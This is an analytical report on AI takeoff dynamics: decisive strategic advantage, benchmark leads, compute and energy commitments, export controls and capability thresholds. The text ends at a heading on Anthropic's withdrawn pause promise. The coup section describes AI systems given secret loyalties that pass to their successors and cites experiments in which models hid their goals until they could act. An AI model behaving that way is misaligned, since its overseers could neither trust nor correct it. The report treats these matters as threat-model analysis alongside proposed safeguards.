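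These measures need many agencies to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is bad at this. It had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments that don't invest in resilience to impose harsher and less effective controls later. That would mean the time for investing in resilience is limited, though they don't estimate how long it is.

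## Small leads and decisive advantage

A gradual takeoff could give one company or country what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others if it chooses to. It might not use this advantage, because its leaders may be too cautious or too principled, or may not realise how far ahead they are. An attempt could also fail. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it never tried to dominate the Soviet Union, though historians can dispute whether it had enough bombs to do so. A lead can build up gradually without anyone intending it, but the leader must choose whether to use it, and has only a limited time to do so if rivals are catching up.

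### A lead of months in a fast takeoff

Many people who expect a gradual takeoff doubt that any AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. They argue that large jumps are rare and that one project is unlikely to invent more than the rest of the world combined, so the leader's rivals would be only slightly weaker and could unite against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo assumed a takeoff like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project or AI system would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

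The argument begins with military history. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference d between two players' scores:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 91 percent of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. By this reasoning, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier on several occasions in the past 300 years. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

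If a 30-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage at the industrial pace, 3 years might be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and less than four months when it is 100 times faster. Leads of that size are fairly common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. Kokotajlo expected AI secrets to leak only a little faster than secrets do now, because leaks depend on people. He also expected investors to support a company for years while it kept its discoveries to itself. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades.

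In the essay's main example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years during the industrial revolution. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range reaches the 30 years the argument requires.

One commenter also disputed the history, objecting that the Germany of 1939, moved to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 couldn't supply enough for its tanks. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe first, or rebuilt its economy within a year or two. The same commenter pointed to Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States invaded with far better weapons in 2001 and still suffered a political defeat.

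### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument after finding a mistake that, as far as Kokotajlo could tell, none of the critics had noticed. It confused two ways of measuring a lead. One can count the ideas that only the leader has, or the time a follower would need to catch up:

lead in years = ideas only the leader has ÷ ideas the follower gains each year

Suppose the leader has 100 unshared ideas. If the field finds 50 ideas a year, the follower is two years behind. If the field speeds up to 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put the follower about ten weeks behind. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 unshared ideas.

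Kokotajlo compares two competing projects to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows from 30 metres at 10 metres a second to 90 metres at 30 metres a second, while the delay stays at three seconds. A project's lead would behave this way if every project kept all its ideas secret. In practice, the leader might find only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and take the other 90 percent from public research, as if a strong wind supplied most of both cars' acceleration. The distance would then grow only slightly, and the delay would become much shorter.

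Suppose the leading project starts the year 100 unshared ideas ahead of the follower. Over the year, both get 450 public ideas, and the leader finds 50 more of its own while the follower finds 40. The lead grows to 110 ideas, but the follower gains 490 ideas a year, so it is still less than three months behind.

In the original argument, faster progress shortened the lead a project needed, but the project could keep the lead it had. With a tenfold speed-up, the required lead falls from 30 years to 3. But a two-year lead made of a fixed stock of ideas also falls, to 0.2 years. That is still a fifteenth of what the leader needs, so the acceleration alone has brought it no closer to dominance. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

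Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a fast enough takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. But the argument that the leader would keep such a lead for several years had failed. Even in a takeoff lasting several years, though, Kokotajlo thought one company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start. Another reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, which would make the mistake less damaging. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and conceded that the model was crude. By then, Kokotajlo had shifted focus from decisive advantage to points of no return, which AI could bring about even if no single group could conquer the world.

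### Companies and countries

Christiano disagreed with the 2019 essay for a different reason, which the correction doesn't affect. A company needs computers, energy and other people's inventions, and it pays for them by selling its own inventions. If a company kept extremely valuable AI to itself, competitors that sold theirs would earn more, buy more computing power and overtake it. To own more computing power than all its competitors combined, a company would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending.

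The strength of this objection depends on whether selling a technology reveals how it works. Another commenter observed that Google sells the use of its search engine while keeping its workings secret, and Kokotajlo accepted the point. An AI company can do the same by charging for answers while keeping the model on its own machines. A government, unlike a company, could also tax a booming AI industry and spend the money on a secret project, which would then grow along with the industry.

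Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Size explains much of the difference. The estimate of 30 years came from comparing large countries, and a commenter noted that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was only about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about seventeen times to match the world. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide, since Cortés had an even smaller share of the resources of the region he conquered. Kokotajlo also had in mind a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism, more than one fighting it.

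### What a capability lead is worth

A faster takeoff also has an effect in the leader's favour. If capability grows exponentially and the leader keeps the same lead in time, the ratio between its capability and the follower's is:

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A six-month lead is a ratio of 1.4 if capability doubles every year. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 3.2.

| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 12 months | Ratio if capability doubles every 3.6 months |
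|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 10.1 |

Whether the leader gains overall depends on how fast its lead in time shrinks relative to the doubling time. If the lead fell from six months to 1.8 while the doubling time fell from 12 months to 3.6, the leader would remain about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If the lead shrank by less than that, the leader would pull further ahead in capability even though its rivals were fewer months behind.

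A ratio of 3.2 in METR's measure means that if the leader's AI can complete 27-hour software tasks half the time, the follower's can complete tasks of about eight and a half hours at the same rate. That gap could matter a great deal in a contest between software engineers, but it doesn't make the leader 3.2 times as likely to win a war, or give it any factories, soldiers or legal authority. A weaker rival with nuclear weapons can still destroy cities. Hong's tests also showed that a good score is not the same as useful work. A capability gives the leader power only if it produces something that opponents can't copy or resist in time, such as a weapon or a way into their computers. The lead needed could be very different for each of these.

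### How close the leading developers are

The leading companies are so close that their order depends on who tests them. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the two-point overall gap is about seven weeks of progress. If the same delay applied to METR's tasks, the leader's time horizon would be only about 1.4 times as long.

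By November, Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, had placed GPT-6 Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on a different index in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The indexes combine different tests, so a model can have a statistically clear lead on one and trail on the other.

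The order also changes quickly. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with a best score of 58, and Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, already behind OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 held its record lead alone for only about a week before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and both models are now at the top.

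These figures could understate the real gaps. The October version of the index gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. With this change, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one that others can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Followers may be further behind than they look on public tests. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test. If a company kept its strongest system for its own research, as Kokotajlo expected leading companies to do, its lead would not appear on any of these indexes.

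Countries differ much more in computing power than the leading companies do in test scores. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This fits Christiano's view that a state is better placed than a company to pull ahead. But several competing companies use the American share, and the US government would have to bring them together before it could use that computing power for a single project.

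### Taking over one state

A small group could gain enormous power without outpacing the rest of the world if it took over a state that was already strong. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a few people, or even one, could do this in an established democracy. The paper assumes AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025 and can outperform top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

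A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, with AI systems loyal to one person. The chief executive of an AI company could order its systems to build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to each later generation, including the systems an army eventually bought. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack the military's existing robots. They might not need to control most of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

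Having several equally advanced companies would make a coup less likely but wouldn't rule it out, since an executive or official could misuse a position inside any of them. The lead that matters is the one this person has over the people who are supposed to check them, such as auditors, courts and other parts of the army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a dispute with a rival. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. That purchase could be a decision point years before a coup, even if nobody involved was planning one. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce might stay in power indefinitely and, if their country had the most advanced AI, might go on to dominate other countries.

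Most of this is reasoning from scenarios. Forethought cites experiments in which AI models hid their goals until they could act on them, but such a model is very different from an army that has passed military tests. The proposed safeguards include searching models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Leaders seeking power could dismantle some of these safeguards, so the safeguards have to be in place early. Today's leaders have a selfish reason to agree to them, because no leader knows who would otherwise carry out the coup.

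### Pivotal acts

Some people worried about AI want a careful developer to use a decisive lead deliberately. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act". *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the term to a definition based on large positive effects a billion years from now. The definition is deliberately narrow. In an accompanying example, someone deals cards until an ace appears, with a red ace standing for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a disastrous one. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent wouldn't count, even though it would be very desirable.

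Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is using AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Unlike better public debate, this would stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything so powerful. Pivotal acts don't have to be destructive. For example, an AI could scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that they could do a century's work on AI safety in about four days.

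Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that a careful developer's success would be worthless if somebody else then built a dangerous system, but denies that the developer must stop everyone else by force. Before its AI was powerful enough to do that, the developer would probably have other alarming capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who would then support regulation. Critch also thinks that planning such an intervention, often called a "pivotal act", does harm long before anyone carries it out. Competitors who feared an attack would race harder, and the developer would have to hire people willing to sabotage others. Some of those employees might turn on the developer itself. Critch is open to emergency tools for destroying the hardware of an AI that has escaped control, but doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

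Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* instead proposes that many states and companies make the change in parts. They could secure the internet and install devices that disable computers running rogue AI, with each government responsible for its own territory. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague, and asked who would run the devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. This is a serious objection to the example but a weaker one to the general approach, since governments could start with measures that need less force.

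Another participant in the discussion separated two meanings of "safer". A company that gives up pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster might still follow because nobody stopped the next company. How much this matters depends on whether smaller steps could work. A critic of pivotal acts thought people disagreed about that partly because they made different assumptions about continuity. People who expect sharp turns look for one powerful action, while people who expect smoother change look for many small ones that add up. The critic gave a planned pivotal act around a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. The other participant denied relying on any general belief in discontinuity and compared a pivotal act to a key that fits a particular lock.

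A gradual takeoff makes forceful pivotal acts harder. Burning every GPU would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage over every government that wanted to keep its chips. A developer seven weeks ahead would have little reason to think it had one. Waiting for a larger lead could let competitors catch up, but acting too early could start a war. Critch's process would need a much smaller lead, but rivals would have to cooperate while each still hoped to win.

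## Compute and energy commitments made years ahead

The leading AI companies overtake one another within weeks, but they do it with computing power (compute) arranged much earlier. A company often has to order compute before it has built the AI that will run on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarises how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the difficulty in December 2025. Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it has too little capacity, but it might not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it has too much. Some of the decisive choices in a takeoff could therefore be investments that companies have already made.

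Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), a trade newsletter article, reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A company ordering compute today has to sign the contract before it can test the AI it will run on that compute. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their present pace, that AI will be able to complete tasks of 270 to 860 hours, compared with 27 hours now.

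### Lead times

Some parts of the supply chain take much longer than 18 months. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, warned in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that a data centre can be running in two to three years, but the power system behind it usually takes longer. The table gives an example for each main stage. The transformer figure is a 2025 average from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The times are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different starting points.

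| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024 | About 4.5 years |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit | Amkor broke ground in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028 | Over 2 years |
| Grid connection | New transmission lines in advanced economies (IEA) | 4 to 8 years |
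| Large transformer | Average wait for delivery (Wood Mackenzie) | About 2.5 years |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and planned to make about 20 a year | About 4 years of production |
| Nuclear restart | Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner later hoped to restart in 2027 | About 3 years |
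| New reactor | Vogtle 3 in Georgia, from the start of construction in 2013 to commercial operation in 2023 | About 10 years |

Companies can work on several of these stages at once, so the slowest one determines when a site opens. A chip plant or reactor that someone decided to build today could not be running in 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass human AI researchers. If that forecast is right, the world's total compute then will depend mostly on decisions made in 2026 or earlier, though companies and governments can still compete over who uses it.

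The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, and expected them to use around 945 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. Forecasts for single countries are very uncertain. In a 2024 report for the US Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. This makes it hard for a utility to decide whether to build a power line that takes eight years, because the high estimate is nearly twice the low one only a few years ahead.

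Some AI companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site. Anthropic plans to run some of its facilities on their own gas-fired generators, and has agreed to pay for the fuel with no price cap.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic had to disclose its main contracts in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, used the filing to work out when Anthropic can leave each deal. Anthropic later raised some of the minimum commitments, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the new amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Broadcom figure comes from a draft that Reuters saw in September and KSL described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

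| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a similar breach; also for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
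| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only if one side defaults |

Press totals vary because they cover different layers of these agreements. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its own table of commitments. Anthropic gives the most complete figure. On November 2 it put all its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and eight days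 later it raised this to $900.9 billion.

Of that sum, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest, about half the total, is due from 2031 to 2045. Some of the contracts for power and buildings last 20 years. The earliest and latest serious forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every task are also roughly 20 years apart, so Anthropic's agreements would cover almost any kind of takeoff.

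Anthropic made most of these commitments quickly. According to Global Data Center Hub, its fixed and minimum purchases rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and leases that hadn't yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Anthropic committed to spending $900 billion by signing and enlarging one contract after another, not through a single decision. Between September and November alone, its minimum commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion.

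### Economic weight

Anthropic is one of several buyers. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts this at an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

The effect on output so far is much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate what the US economy would look like without the data centres. In the model, the build-out alone raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because companies import most of the equipment. The build-out and the accompanying stock market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and it leaves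 out any gains in productivity.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate compatible with the previous one. Three Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent. Their figure looks larger because it is an annual rate, which adds about 0.18 percent to GDP in one quarter.

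These figures matter for whether a government could afford to stop the build-out. In Furman's model, ending the data centre boom and losing the AI stock gains would have roughly the opposite effect of the boom, but faster. The slowdown would be unpleasant, though much smaller than the one in the US in 2008. The economy also doesn't yet rely on what the data centres produce. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI little or not at all, and that its effects on national productivity still appear small. Stopping would cost more if spending reached Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, or if firms reorganised their work around AI.

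### How commitments hold

Sunk costs can keep a project going even when everyone involved regrets starting it. Money already spent shouldn't itself affect what a company does next, but it reduces how much remains to be paid. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and turns out to be worth 60. A company that knew this in advance wouldn't start building, but one that had already spent 70 would still finish, because the remaining 30 buys something worth 60.

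Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay, so it pays a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Leaving the chips idle would save it almost nothing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the commitments falling due over the following year. Revenue is growing so fast that this comparison will soon be out of date, but Anthropic could not stop selling AI for a year and keep paying its suppliers.

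A pause in training alone would be much cheaper. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more compute than it has, so it could let them use the chips it normally reserves for research. The contracts therefore discourage withdrawing products more than delaying the next model, although a company that fell behind its competitors would eventually lose customers.

Customers have committed to far less. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Anthropic told investors it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Amodei has said that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. The plan does not protect it against the worst outcomes, and it depends on the forecasts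 being accurate.

Anthropic's financing also rewards growth. Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion to rent chips, at 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Google will provide up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets, and Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches compute milestones. Zinner notes that Anthropic has exceeded the revenue targets in the past. A company that slowed down to deal with a safety problem might miss such targets and lose access to money just as its income fell.

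Other people depend on these payments. A developer can borrow to build a data centre or a gas plant because a tenant has promised to pay for it, so the developer's lenders also have an interest in the tenant's growth. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly pay for data centres through debt structures that hide the real risk. Local governments gain construction jobs and tax revenue, though a finished data centre employs few people. Developers, lenders and local governments all have reasons to oppose a halt, which is how path dependence usually works. They do not all need the same company to succeed, however, since a county that taxes a data centre can also tax its next owner.

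A data centre also ties its owner to one government. The state where it stands can tax it, inspect it, cut its power or seize it, and the owner can't move it. This makes large sites useful to regulators, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is much harder to copy or hide than software.

### The value of waiting

If a commitment is hard to undo, it may be better to wait for more information, as Arrow and Fisher argued about the redwoods. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) describes how Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck generalised this argument in 1994 by comparing the opportunity to invest to a financial option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price. A company that invests uses up the option, so it should demand more than a small expected profit before it commits.

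Suppose a site costs 100 and, once built, is worth either 160 or 60, with equal chance. The company will know which in a year. If it builds now, it expects to gain:

(0.5 × 160) + (0.5 × 60) − 100 = 10

If it waits, it can build only when the news is good. At a discount rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth:

0.5 × (160 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 27

Building now looks profitable, but waiting is worth almost three times as much because the company avoids the bad case. The result depends on nobody else taking the opportunity. If rivals would capture a quarter of the site's value during the year, the good case is worth only 120 to a company that waits:

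0.5 × (120 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 9

Building at once is now slightly better than waiting. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the loss to rivals reaches a little under 24 percent or, even without rivals, if it raises the cost of the site from 100 to 138. Late buyers of compute do pay more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and told investors that this costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

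A company can also commit in stages. Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", accelerators being AI chips. Suppose the building costs 20 and the chips cost 80. The company pays for the building now and buys the chips in a year if the news is good. If having the building is enough to keep rivals from taking any of the value, this is worth:

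−20 + 0.5 × (160 − 80) ÷ 1.1 = 16

| Strategy | No rivals | Rivals take a quarter of the value from a company that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 27 | 9 |
| Pay for the building now, decide on chips later | 16 | 16 |

Staging is the best strategy in the race because it risks only 20 on the uncertain part. It also postpones the more important choice until people know more about the AI that the chips would run. But a company that has promised to pay rent for 20 years has risked more than the cost of waiting a year, so the real advantage of staging is probably smaller than in the example.

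These calculations include only profit. If waiting the extra year would also let people learn whether the next generation of AI was safe, everyone would benefit from the information, but the company that waited would lose out to its rivals. Each company could then have good reason to build now even if all of them would prefer a rule that made everyone wait, as with the ten firms that delegated their decisions to AI. A government could impose such a rule on companies in its territory, but it would face the same problem with foreign rivals.

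### What owners can resell, cancel or replace

Many of these commitments are less permanent than they look. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, after the initial period. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would end by about the end of June 2027, and it would owe at most about $22 billion of the headline $120.5 billion from December 2026 onward. Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity.

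Chips also become outdated quickly. If new chips did 40 percent more work per dollar each year, a chip bought in 2031 would do more than five times as much work as one bought for the same price in 2026. A company that bought a huge number of chips in 2026 and then stopped would have little of its advantage left by then. To stay ahead, it would have to keep buying, and each purchase would give the company, its lenders or its government another chance to change course.

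The parts that last longest are usually easier to reuse. A building can hold whichever chips its owner wants, and Anthropic already runs its models on four chip families. A power line or transformer can serve a factory or a town. Gas plants that developers build for one tenant's data centres are an exception, according to Global Data Center Hub, because there may be nobody else nearby to buy the power.

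Reselling compute reverses the investment only for the seller. When telecommunications companies went bankrupt after the boom of the 1990s, new owners bought their cables cheaply and used them. If an AI company failed in the same way, its investors would lose their money, but a competitor could take over the chips. The world would have as much compute as before, possibly under the control of a less careful developer.

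A single company's compute purchase is a poor candidate for a decision point in humanity's future, even though identifiable people make it in a limited time and much of the cost is unrecoverable. When demand exceeds supply, chips that one company declines to buy mostly go to another, so the purchase does little to change how much AI research the world does. It could matter far more for which company leads. Suppose two developers are seven weeks apart and one secures twice as much compute for 2027. That contract might determine which of them automates AI research first, and it could turn out to be pivotal if they would use the lead very differently, though nobody could know this when signing it.

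The compute and energy build-out as a whole probably has a large effect on the speed of takeoff, but no group of people chose it. It grew out of hundreds of separate contracts, most of them reasonable responses to what competitors were doing.

### Data centre moratoria

Governments can stop construction, and several have. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter efficiency rules. Developers meanwhile built many data centres across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. In Ireland, the grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin in 2021. Data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024.

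Both governments acted mainly because of local pressure on land and electricity. Such moratoriums are easy to lift and have little effect on global AI progress, because companies can build elsewhere. A national moratorium in the United States, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would have a larger effect, because most of the world's new AI computing power has gone there.

Even an American moratorium would work slowly. Suppose the government stopped issuing permits for one year from January 2027, and a site takes two years to build after it gets a permit. Construction already under way would continue, so compute would keep growing as before until 2029, when no new sites would open for a year. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, the moratorium would not affect how much compute they have. If they would otherwise arrive in 2030, it could delay them by several months,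 which would help only if people used the time to make AI safer. For faster results, the government would have to restrict the use of existing chips.

### Exports and sites abroad

A government that allows chip exports or approves a data centre abroad is choosing who will hold compute. These decisions involve few people, sometimes a single head of state, and can shift large amounts of compute at once.

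The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip from the previous generation, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. A later president could stop further sales but could not recall chips that Nvidia had already delivered.

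Whether a chip export is irreversible depends on when AI takes over AI research. Chips that arrive in 2026 might remain useful until about 2031. If AI takes over in 2027, the buyer would still have them when they mattered most, and the sale would be effectively irreversible. If that happened in 2040, the chips would have been obsolete for years, and the exporter would have had several more chances to decide. A fast takeoff therefore makes export decisions harder to undo.

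It is less certain that a sale is pivotal. A country that can't buy American chips can make its own, smuggle them, or rent compute in a third country. If it could replace 80 percent of the missing compute in these ways, the decision would affect only the remaining 20 percent. Refusing to sell also gives the buyer a stronger reason to develop its own chip industry, and the exporter can't undo that by agreeing to sell later. Supporters and opponents of export controls disagree mainly about how quickly that industry would develop.

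Building a data centre abroad divides control between two governments. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirates would control the land and the electricity. The United States could refuse to send new chips, and American companies running the site could withdraw their software and staff. The American side would have much less leverage in the first few years after a large delivery than later, when the chips had aged and the Emirates needed replacements.

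Control over the machines that make chips may last longer than control over the chips themselves. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features of advanced chips. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed ASML to ship them to China. It could change this policy at any time, but once the machines were shipped, it could not take them back or undo the experience Chinese engineers gained from using them. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, refusing keeps an option open. The option may lose value, however, because Chinese researchers are developing their own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they had built a prototype.

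Of these commitments, large exports of chips and chipmaking machines come closest to the definition of a decision point. A few officials make the choice, the exports can't be taken back once shipped, and the choice could change which countries can build the most advanced AI. The 2019 decision is the best example so far, even though ASML's machines had improved gradually for years and no AI system had made a sudden leap.

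## Release decisions and capability thresholds

A company that has secured its compute still has to decide what to train on it and who may use the result. When progress is gradual, the company has no obvious place to stop, because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last. Several developers have therefore chosen their own stopping points, called capability thresholds. These are levels on a gradual measure at which a company or government has said in advance that it will act.

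### What companies measure and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment.

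OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

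At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, top executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions. The executives who would order a halt to development also run the business that would lose money from it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and plans for changing the framework itself.

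It is often hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 4 succeed without the model and 10 with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31. If the company had set its threshold at 10 points, it could not tell whether the model had reached it. With the same success rates in groups four times as large, the interval would run from about 7 to 23, which still includes the threshold.

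When Anthropic (2026) revised its framework in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end. Tests of other abilities also reach their limits. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could then measure.

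Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by. METR reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research and noted that the assessment relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, such as internal tests and monitoring.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

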